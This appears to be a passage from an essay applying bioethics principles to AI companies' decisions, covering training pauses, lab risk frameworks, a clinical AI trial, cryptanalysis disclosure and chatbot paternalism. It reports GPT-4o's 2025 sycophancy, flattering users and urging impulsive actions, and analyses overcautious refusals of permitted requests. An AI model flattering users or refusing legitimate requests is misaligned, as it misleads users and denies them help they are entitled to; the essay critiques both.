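The nearest thing to a stopping rule in practice came in August 2026, when, Constantin reports, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might be extremely capable at hacking. OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing required. That is a substantial precaution, but OpenAI itself decides when to pause and resume training.

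A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a "safety case", an argument much like the assurance case that Porter and colleagues recommend. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

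An AI company can replace a model within about a day if the model runs on the company's own computers, while a recalled drug may sit in bathroom cabinets for years. The company loses this advantage over drug makers once people have downloaded the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, went through several of these safeguards and still reached the public with a serious flaw. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

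OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than its testers' unease and released the update.

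The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The update was therefore in use for four to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

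The evidence for releasing the update was weaker than it looked. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a good A/B test result was to be expected whether the update improved the model or made it sycophantic. Judging a painkiller by how pleasant patients find it has the same flaw, because an addictive drug would also rate well. The testers' unease was the only warning that did not depend on users' approval.

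OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update was mainly negligent. The company had discussed the model's risk of sycophancy for some time and was already researching emotional reliance, so it had reason to test for sycophancy but did not. The release was not clearly reckless, because the testers' warning was vague. OpenAI did not report that the update had injured anyone, but carelessly imposing a risk breaches non-maleficence even if nobody gets hurt.

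OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call" and changed its process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early, which is better than an ordinary A/B test because volunteers know they are testing something. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but the company still judges for itself whether a warning is serious enough to block a release.

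### What the laboratories call unacceptable risk

The large developers publish safety frameworks for the worst dangers, which specify when a model needs stronger protection. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones.

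A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague". The criticism is fair, because the wording doesn't specify how much risk may remain. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

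The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers disasters such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold.

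Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes its thresholds in words. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the current version, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It now publishes regular reports explaining whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

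OpenAI and Anthropic both take their rivals' behavior into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic requires approval from its board and a separate oversight trust when a decision depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This argument has some merit, because a second dangerous model adds less danger if criminals can already use the first. But the second model also gives criminals another set of safeguards to try to break, and each company can use the other's release to justify its own.

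OpenAI gives numbers for the size of a harm, and Anthropic gives a few for capabilities, such as an AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress. Neither states the highest probability of disaster it would accept. Section headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) use terms such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

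The companies have a reasonable excuse for describing the risk in words, because no one has a record of past AI disasters from which to calculate a rate, and an invented figure would look more exact than it is. But "very unlikely" could describe a 1 in 20 chance or a 1 in 20,000 chance. If a disaster would kill 1,000 people, the first means 50 expected deaths and the second means 0.05. A company could publish a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, and explain how it got there. Outside experts could then say which end they believed and whether even the lower risk was acceptable.

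## Beneficence and the good developers owe

Beneficence is the duty to do good. A developer could take every reasonable precaution against harm and still release a product that benefits nobody. Companies appeal to beneficence whenever they defend a release by pointing to its benefits. People agree less about how much good a company owes, and to whom, than about the harm it must avoid.

### Duty, generosity and special ties

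The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes beneficence as a continuum. It runs from small obligations, such as helping a stranger with a heavy door, through stricter ones, such as rescuing someone at little risk to oneself, to acts beyond duty, such as a doctor treating patients in a deadly epidemic without protective equipment. Philosophers disagree about where duty ends. Bernard Gert held that people have no general duty to help, only duties that come with a job or another role. Peter Singer argued in his early work that well-off people must give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieves.

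Most moral philosophers think that some ways of helping others are a duty and some go beyond it. On their view, an AI company that gives hospitals in poor countries free access to its best model is probably being generous, but a company whose chatbot answers a message about an overdose without mentioning the emergency services has failed in a duty.

People owe some help to anyone and more to those in their care. A nurse, for example, can't choose which of her patients to look after. Cullity's explanation in *Beneficence* is that someone who presents herself as a nurse or a financial adviser entitles people to expect that she will conscientiously look after their health or finances. Developers can create similar expectations. A company that advertises a reading tutor for children owes them a serious attempt to teach them to read, and it hasn't made one if it only tested whether they enjoyed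 the app. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot promises something vaguer, and has no bond with users like the one between a doctor and a patient.

Beauchamp and Childress also separate positive beneficence, which requires people to provide benefits and prevent harm, from utility, which requires them to weigh benefits against risks and costs. A team that builds live captions for deaf patients is practicing positive beneficence. Utility also requires the team to ask how often a wrong caption could mislead a patient about a dose, and whether a human interpreter would be worth the extra money. Beauchamp and Childress treat utility as one prima facie duty among several, whereas John Stuart Mill made it the supreme principle of morality. On their view, a developer who shows that a product does more good than harm hasn't yet shown that releasing it is right.

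### The duty to rescue

Beauchamp and Childress think that a person must help even a stranger if five conditions hold:

- The stranger risks serious loss or damage to their life, health or another basic interest.
- The rescuer's action is necessary to prevent this, alone or together with what others do.
- The action will probably prevent it.
- The action would not impose very significant risks, costs or burdens on the rescuer.
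- The benefit that the stranger can expect outweighs whatever the rescuer is likely to lose.

Suppose staff at a chatbot company, while fixing a bug, notice that dozens of parents in one city have described signs of kidney failure in children who took the same cough syrup. The company had nothing to do with the syrup, but children's lives are at risk, and the health authority could test a bottle and order a recall. The company can ask whether somebody else has already reported the problem. A report would take an employee an hour and need not name any user. As far as the company can tell, all five conditions hold, so it must report what it knows, just as a pharmacist would have to.

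It is harder to say whether the company should look for such cases. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* defends a limited duty to look for people who need rescue, which applies only if looking is a small burden and the expected benefit is large by comparison. Software that counts reports of poisoning across millions of chats might be a small burden for the company. But its users would lose some privacy, and the five conditions cover only the burden on the rescuer. The company would have to weigh its users' privacy separately, which favors automatic counts over having employees read conversations.

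In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, Rulli and Millum (2014) doubt that the duty ends as soon as a rescue becomes expensive. Many people think, for example, that a man should push his sports car into the path of a train if that would safely save a child on the tracks. Wherever the limit on expense is, a month of engineers' time is a small cost to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Rulli and Millum also worry about how many rescues the duty would require. Researchers in sub-Saharan Africa who cheaply treat a participant for malaria could just as cheaply treat many of that person's neighbors. A company with hundreds of millions of users encounters even more people in danger, but the objection is weaker when software provides the help. Once engineers have written a good reply to a message about an overdose, showing it to another thousand people costs almost nothing. The objection remains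 strong for help that needs staff, such as a phone call to each user.

People also tend to rescue an identifiable victim before helping a larger number of anonymous ones. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, died after Oregon's public insurance refused him a bone marrow transplant, and the outrage helped prompt a reform of the state's health system. Rulli and Millum argue that a victim's visibility is not a moral reason to help that person first. An AI company makes this mistake when it fixes a flaw that was recently in the news before a more common one whose victims nobody has named.

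### Who should benefit

Adam Smith thought it pointless to expect benevolence from a butcher, a brewer or a baker. Milton Friedman argued that a company's only legitimate purpose is to maximize its shareholders' profits. According to stakeholder theory, managers instead have obligations to everyone who affects the business or is affected by it, such as employees, customers and local communities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many writers on business ethics still regard benefiting the whole world as an ideal that nobody can demand of a company.

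The disagreement has practical consequences. For example, a company that sells AI note-taking software to clinics has clinic managers as its customers. They may want shorter visits and higher bills, so a company that cares only about them will concentrate on billing codes. The users are doctors, who want to type less. Patients never use the software, but they could be hurt if it records the wrong allergy, so the company should make doctors stop and confirm allergies and doses, even if the doctors find this annoying. Future patients would benefit if the company published its error rates for other developers to learn from, though its sales department may object.

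The company owes its customers what the contract promises. It owes the patients more, because it sells the software for use in their care and knows that the clinic will rely on it. Its duty to future patients is less strict, because it has no relationship with any of them. But publishing error rates takes little effort and could prevent serious injuries, so the reasoning behind the duty to rescue applies.

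Something can please people without benefiting them. Cullity describes a parent who happily believes that their children are flourishing and their work is well regarded, when neither is true. The illusion is pleasant, but it does not make the parent well off. The same goes for a user whose chatbot praises a hopeless business plan.

### Social value and equipoise

In medicine, anyone who wants to test a promising treatment on people must meet two requirements. One is social value, which means the study must be likely to produce information that matters for people's health. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016) require this of all health research on people. CIOMS, an international council of medical organizations, prepared the guidelines with the World Health Organization. A rigorous study can still lack social value, for example if earlier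 research has answered its question or if no doctor would act on the result.

"Seeding trials", which drug companies run to get doctors used to prescribing a new drug, also fail the test. In *The Social Value Misconception in Clinical Research*, Earl, Dawson and Rid (2024) cite a Merck trial that officially compared the side effects of two painkillers. Marketing executives had designed it mainly to speed up adoption of Merck's own drug, rofecoxib.

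A free pilot of an AI tutor in fifty schools would resemble a seeding trial if the company's main aim was to make teachers depend on the product before raising the price. For the pilot to have social value, researchers would have to measure what pupils learn, compare it with what pupils learn without the tutor, and publish the results even if the tutor makes no difference.

The other demand is equipoise, which is uncertainty among experts about which option in a trial is better. If doctors already know which treatment works best, they shouldn't assign patients to treatments at random. London (2020), in *Equipoise*, traces the term to the law professor Charles Fried, who in 1974 required each individual doctor to be undecided. This rule is impractical because a conscientious doctor nearly always leans one way, so few trials could begin, and early results would sway undecided doctors long before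 those results were reliable. The rule would also permit pointless trials of treatments that doctors already know to be equally good.

In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed judging equipoise by the views of the expert community instead. If some experts favor treatment A and others favor B, a trial is permissible even if no individual expert is undecided. Banning the trial would not help patients, because they would still get A or B depending on which doctor was on duty. London argues that equipoise rests on what free and equal people owe each other, not on the special role of doctors, so it also binds psychologists, economists and other researchers. On that view, equipoise binds AI companies that experiment on people.

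A company should assign people in distress to an AI counselor only if informed experts disagree about whether it is better or worse than the help those people would otherwise get. If experts agree that a new safeguard prevents serious harm, the company must not withhold it from half of its users to measure the effect.

Expert disagreement is a reason to run a trial and, when the stakes are high, a reason not to release widely. A trial can settle the question, while a wide release exposes far more people and usually has no comparison group. A company should release an AI counselor widely only when the evidence would persuade experts who started out skeptical. Low-stakes products, such as an app that suggests recipes, don't need to meet this standard.

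### What people think they are joining

In 1982, Paul Appelbaum and colleagues described psychiatric patients who had joined a study and assumed that doctors were making every decision about their care purely for their benefit. This assumption is called the therapeutic misconception. It can lead people to overestimate what they will gain from a study and to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

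Users of experimental AI probably make a similar mistake. Someone with early access to a health chatbot may assume that they were given the best version, when the company assigned versions at random to test how good they are. Labeling the chatbot "beta" may not correct this assumption, since people can see early access as a privilege. This is a guess by analogy, but researchers could test it by asking users why they think they got their version.

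Volunteers can also be wrong about what a study will do for others, which Earl and colleagues call the social value misconception. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer joined a leukemia trial partly to help future patients, but the trial ended without useful results because too few people enrolled. An AI user who agrees to share conversations "to improve the model" may likewise think they are contributing to science when the company only wants to sell more subscriptions. The mistake matters only to people who care about the purpose, so someone who joins just for free access loses nothing by it.

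A company could prevent much of this confusion with a plain notice: "We don't know which of two versions is better, so we chose yours at random, and it may be the worse one."

### AI Consult in Nairobi

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tool called AI Consult in 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, treat most of the patients. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice they could ignore, and red for a serious concern that they had to acknowledge. The officers made all final decisions.

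Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic from January to April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of them. After a one-month introduction, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

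This is good evidence that the tool improved clinicians' recorded decisions, but weaker evidence that it improved patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. If the difference were real, it would mean about 2,000 fewer such patients across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

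The raters also saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have come from fuller notes. This seems most likely for history-taking errors, which fell the most, by 32%. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

Much of the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, officers often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help and showed each officer how they compared with their peers. A company that sold the same software to a clinic without this support might deliver very little of the measured benefit.

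For patients in the comparison group, AI Consult recorded alerts that nobody saw during the visit. A red alert was far from proof of a mistake, so withholding it was not clearly a failure to rescue. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended green. Before the study, Penda had audited 100 uses of an earlier version and found no harmful advice, but this did not show that alerts would improve live care. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether they would, so there was equipoise.

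A later randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested more rigorously whether patients benefited. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that the trial covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Penda clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation. Six Kenyan family physicians judged that officers with AI Consult produced better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, fell by 23%, but they were so rare that this drop, too, could have been due to chance. A co-author estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

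The trial therefore did not show whether AI Consult makes patients healthier. One officer told NPR that an alert led her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy with a stuffy nose, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. His case shows how the tool can help, but not how often it does. But the tool costs four cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be worth having. The low price also makes it easier to meet the CIOMS guidelines, which require that research in poor communities address local needs and that sponsors try to make successful products available there.

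### Better forecasts for people who never use AI

Since 2025 the US National Hurricane Center has used an AI model from Google DeepMind that has been especially good at forecasting where storms will go. A family on the coast can benefit by hearing a warning on the radio, without ever choosing to use AI. A developer that counted only its own users would miss nearly all of this good. The model's accuracy is also unusually easy to check, because a storm's actual path is known within days. But its accuracy does not establish how many lives it has saved, because a more accurate warning helps only if officials act on it and people have a way to leave and somewhere to go.

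### Does delay cost lives?

Supporters of fast release sometimes argue that if a product could save lives, every month of delay kills people, so the developer has a duty to release it. The argument depends on four premises:

- The product would save lives.
- People can get this benefit only if the company releases the product widely.
- Failing to save people is as bad as killing them.
- Further testing would cost more lives than it saves.

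Companies often claim that a product would save lives before anyone has shown that it would. At Penda, nearly 10,000 encounters were not enough to prove any improvement in patients' health. Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence, because they do not measure whether busy people will read an alert and act on it.

Even if the benefit is real, wide release may be unnecessary. A company whose model is good at catching doctors' mistakes can offer it to clinics first, with training and supervision, instead of releasing a chatbot to everyone because one of its many uses might save lives.

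*Free Riders and Pious Sons*, a defense of the duty to support scientific research, contains a version of the third premise, that failing to prevent harm is "as morally reprehensible, as doing harm directly". Most moral philosophers treat causing harm and failing to prevent it as different wrongs. And if the premise is true, the company can't invoke the duty to prevent harm only to justify a profitable product launch. It would also have to consider giving its product away, or spending its profits on malaria drugs if that would save more people.

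Whether testing causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how quickly people would notice harm after a release. Suppose experts think a hospital tool has a 70% chance of preventing 100 deaths a month and a 30% chance of causing 100 deaths a month, and that a three-month test would show which it does.

| Policy over 24 months | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, never notice harm | 0.7 × 2,400 − 0.3 × 2,400 | 960 |
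| Test for three months, then release only if it works | 0.7 × 2,100 | 1,470 |
| Release now, withdraw after three months if it does harm | 0.7 × 2,400 − 0.3 × 300 | 1,590 |

On these figures, releasing the tool at once saves more lives than testing it first only if hospitals would notice the harm and withdraw it in less than seven months. They could easily take longer if the deaths it causes look like ordinary deaths, especially without a comparison group. A trial in which half the hospitals get the tool immediately is often a better choice, since some patients can benefit while researchers find out whether it works.

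The argument from delay is much more convincing for the hurricane model. Forecasters can check its record against real storms, compare it with other models and overrule it, so withholding it for another season would leave people with worse warnings for little gain in safety. The argument is least convincing when a mistake could be irreversible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends it to a danger that everyone would share when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient.

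## Weighing the principles when they conflict

Beneficence and non-maleficence conflict in the argument about delay, and neither principle includes a rule for choosing between them. Beauchamp and Childress remove some conflicts through specification, which makes the principles more precise, and settle the rest through balancing. According to *Compassionate Principlism*, they use specification mainly to develop policies and balancing to judge particular cases.

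### How specification works

The philosopher Henry Richardson worked out the method in 1990. Furlan explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that one starts with a general norm and adds clauses about who must do what, when, how or to whom. The clauses must be relevant to the norm, and anyone who obeys the new rule must still be obeying the original norm. For example, "respect autonomy" can become a rule that once a patient can no longer decide, doctors must follow the patient's advance directive, which is a set of instructions for later care that the patient wrote while competent.

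Respect for autonomy and beneficence seem to conflict when a patient refuses a treatment that would help. A doctor can follow both principles if autonomy requires accepting a refusal from a competent patient who understands the consequences, and beneficence requires offering effective treatment and explaining it well.

Software security has a familiar convention for applying non-maleficence. Researchers who find a flaw in a company's product tell the company first and publish the details later, often after 90 days. "Do no harm" alone does not specify whom to warn or how long to wait.

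### Balancing and its six conditions

Beauchamp and Childress illustrate balancing with a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her. She considers how urgent the trip is, whether they could go later, and whether a colleague could treat the patient. If the patient will probably die without her, she should stay.

Beauchamp and Childress list the conditions for letting one principle override another. Their 1994 edition had five, and the 2009 edition, which *Challenging Operations* cites, added impartiality as a sixth:

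1. There are better reasons to act on the overriding principle than on the one it overrides.
2. The action has a realistic prospect of achieving its aim.
3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. Whoever infringes the principle minimizes the bad effects.
6. They treat everyone affected impartially.

The third and fourth conditions overlap. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* argues that two similar conditions in a public health framework are logically equivalent. In one example, rewarding tuberculosis patients for finishing their treatment takes priority over detaining them if both would work. Detention fails the third condition because there is a better alternative, and the fourth because it restricts people more than necessary.

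### Publishing dangerous knowledge

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a website or message is authentic. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It was a candidate for a new US government standard, and nobody had yet deployed it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours with occasional guidance from one researcher. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. For its smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

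Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. By December it had a similar problem. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods in the statement.

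The two decisions compromised different principles. Publishing the HAWK attack helped the people choosing a standard, at some risk of helping attackers. Withholding the December findings denied attackers a method, but it kept independent experts from checking the work and left people unsure which of their systems were weak.

| Condition | Publishing the HAWK attack | Withholding the December findings |
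|---|---|---|
| 1. Better reasons | Met: nobody relied on HAWK, and publication could keep a weak scheme out of use | Met: people rely on this cryptography and need time to replace it |
| 2. Realistic prospect | Met: the reviewers could act before adopting HAWK | Met for a while: someone else may find the weaknesses |
| 3. No better alternative | Met: a private warning would have prevented wider checking | Probably met: naming the algorithms would also guide attackers |
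| 4. Smallest infringement | Mostly met: the attack code works only on the smallest version | Partly met: the companies announced the danger and the remedy, but withheld even the exact dates of discovery |
| 5. Minimized bad effects | Met: Anthropic warned the designers in June | Mostly met: the companies restricted access and sped up their own switch to safer standards |
| 6. Impartiality | Met: the attack went to the public mailing list for the standards process | Doubtful: some large companies got private briefings |

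The most debatable part of the HAWK decision is the working code. According to The Hacker News (2026), it can recover a key in under four hours on a powerful server. But it lets other experts confirm the attack, and HAWK had no users for criminals to target. The timing was also good. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new ones.

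The December decision is harder to judge. Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery, and two companies had already found weaknesses independently. It also can't protect all data, because the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Adopting new encryption next year won't protect medical records that an adversary has already copied.

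Still, most organizations can act without knowing the method. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, so the remedy is to switch to those. Withholding the method therefore does defenders fairly little harm. The case for hiding the exact dates is weaker, because outsiders need them to check the companies' claim that they reported "promptly". The companies gave no reason for hiding the dates, though the dates might reveal something about which models made the discovery.

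Impartiality is the most doubtful condition. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and could not share all the details. Briefing firms that protect millions of websites is defensible if the firms use the information to protect everyone who relies on them. But a small hospital or a foreign company got only a general warning. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so people outside the United States may reasonably ask whether it will exploit the weaknesses as well as repair them.

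The verdicts differ because an attacker might be able to use the December findings against people who could not yet protect themselves. Publishing an attack can be acceptable even when the cryptography is in use. Anthropic's July publication also included an attack on a shortened version of AES, probably the most widely used cipher in the world. Publishing it was acceptable because the attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and would be far from practical even against those. If banks had already been using the smallest version of HAWK, publishing working code in July would have been wrong.

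These facts suggest a more specific rule. If nobody could use the attack against a system people rely on, researchers should warn the designers and then publish. Otherwise they should tell those who can repair the system, tell the public what to switch to, and publish the method once users have had a fair chance to switch. The rule doesn't specify how long a fair chance is. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, but a hospital with old equipment may need years longer.

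In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues against another way of avoiding the dilemma, which is to stop looking for such weaknesses. She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time, but not slowing research. Cryptography is strong largely because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. No one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so if honest researchers slow down, adversaries may find the same weaknesses first.

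Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. It is convincing against a permanent halt, which would leave the weaknesses in place with nobody warning about them, but less convincing against a short pause. If only the strongest unreleased models can find a weakness, a pause at the leading companies might also delay attackers. Each discovery also creates a secret that someone could steal. Whether research helps on balance depends on whether defenders replace weak systems faster than attackers catch up.

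### Risky advice and paternalism

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how to complete a seven-day water fast. Such a fast is legal and endangers nobody else, but it can cause fainting and dangerous changes in the body's salts. It is much riskier for someone who takes insulin or has had an eating disorder. Respect for autonomy favors answering, while beneficence and non-maleficence favor caution.

Soft paternalism means intervening for a person's own good when their choice is not really voluntary, for instance because they lack a crucial fact or are too ill to think clearly. Hard paternalism means overriding a choice that is competent, informed and free. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A passer-by may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the danger and wants to cross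 anyway, holding him back is hard paternalism.

Soft paternalism is easier to defend because it helps people do what they would want if they understood the situation. Beauchamp and Childress sometimes accept hard paternalism too. They hold that paternalism becomes easier to justify as the risk grows or the harm becomes less reversible.

A chatbot that asks whether a user who wants to fast takes any medication, and warns them about the salts, hardly overrides the user's choice. Refusing to help a healthy, well-informed adult fast is a mild form of hard paternalism. It is milder than holding someone back on a bridge, because the user can still fast without the chatbot's help.

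The refusal fails the six conditions. The danger to a healthy adult is real, but they can stop the fast at any time, so the reasons for overriding their choice are not clearly better than the reasons for respecting it. A refusal is also unlikely to prevent the fast, and it may send the user to a website with worse advice. A better alternative is to explain who should never fast, which symptoms mean they must stop, and why they should see a doctor first. One clear warning infringes autonomy less than a lecture in every reply. If the chatbot refuses, it should do so openly, because a deliberately vague answer could leave the user thinking there is nothing more to know. It also should not treat people as less competent because they write badly.

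The verdict changes if the user mentions taking insulin. A usual dose without food can kill, so the chatbot should withhold the plan and urge the user to speak to a doctor before skipping meals. This is soft paternalism if the user didn't know about the danger, and hard paternalism if they understand it and still insist. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether hard paternalism is right in this case.

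A chatbot often can't tell these users apart, so its developer has to choose a policy for everyone who might send the same message. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists three aims: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI acknowledges that these aims can conflict and tells the model to follow a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users'. Within these limits, OpenAI wants users to have as much autonomy as is safe. On medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give people the information they need, be clear about its limits and point them to a professional.

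The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 deals with the conflict more directly. When someone asks about a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, but without moralizing or adding needless caveats. For borderline requests, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best for the group as a whole.

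Both documents seem to support explaining the fast to a healthy adult, with a warning. Anthropic's gives clearer guidance on a risk to the user alone, because it specifies which side the model should favor. A chain of command establishes whose instructions count, but not how much danger an adult may choose. OpenAI's third aim raises a separate problem, because a refusal meant to protect the company from a lawsuit isn't for the user's good. Such a refusal is not paternalism, and the company shouldn't present it as concern for the user. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match its document.

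### The objection that principles are only a checklist

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert introduced the word "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism. As Annoni (2026) reconstructs their argument in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Mill's principle of utility summarizes a whole theory, so anyone unsure how to apply it can go back to the theory. Beauchamp and Childress took ideas from several incompatible theories without keeping the theories themselves. Clouser and Gert therefore considered their principles a list of things to think about, which helps only when people already know what to do. They later wrote with Charles Culver that "when guidance is needed", the principles "are of no use".

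If no one decides in advance how much weight each principle carries, an AI company could defend almost any decision by choosing the principle that supports it. It could appeal to beneficence when it wants to release a model, to non-maleficence when it wants to keep its methods secret, and to autonomy when a user gets hurt.

Beauchamp and Childress concede part of the objection. They say that unspecified principles are little more than a classification scheme, and that they never meant to offer a complete moral theory. The principles get their content from specification, which draws on law, professional rules, widely shared moral beliefs and judgments about particular cases. People adjust all of these until they fit together.

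This reply works fairly well for the cryptography cases. Once the facts are known, a usable rule follows that both a utilitarian and a Kantian could accept. Clouser and Gert might answer that sensible people would have reached the same rule without any principles. Perhaps they would, but going through the conditions also exposed the missing dates and the unequal briefings, which are easy to overlook if one asks only whether secrecy was justified. The conditions can therefore be useful as a checklist, like those pilots use, even if they have no theory behind them.

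The reply is much weaker for the informed insulin user. Specification can require a chatbot to check for ignorance or illness, but if it finds neither, respecting a competent adult's wish still conflicts with protecting them from a serious danger to their life. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, argues that the conditions remove avoidable conflicts but don't help with the rest. The first condition requires better reasons but doesn't define what makes them better, and the others mostly help people find a less harmful option.

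Tomlinson uses the example of Larry McAfee, a paralyzed man who wanted to disconnect his ventilator and die. Beauchamp and Childress agreed with the court that his right to refuse treatment outweighed the state's interest in preserving his life. But they also held that paternalism is easier to justify when the harm is greater and less reversible, and death is completely irreversible. They didn't explain why autonomy took priority anyway. McAfee later changed his mind after disability groups offered him somewhere better to live. The third condition would have helped by directing attention to such alternatives, but it couldn't have settled the matter if there had been none.

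More specification doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's instruction to lean towards autonomy is a specification, and a developer could just as easily write one that leans towards safety. Furlan notes the objection that people can't choose between such rules until they have decided which principle matters more. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) traces the difficulty to the lack of a theory of what is good for people. Such a theory might explain, for instance, how much a longer life is worth to someone who would rather live dangerously.

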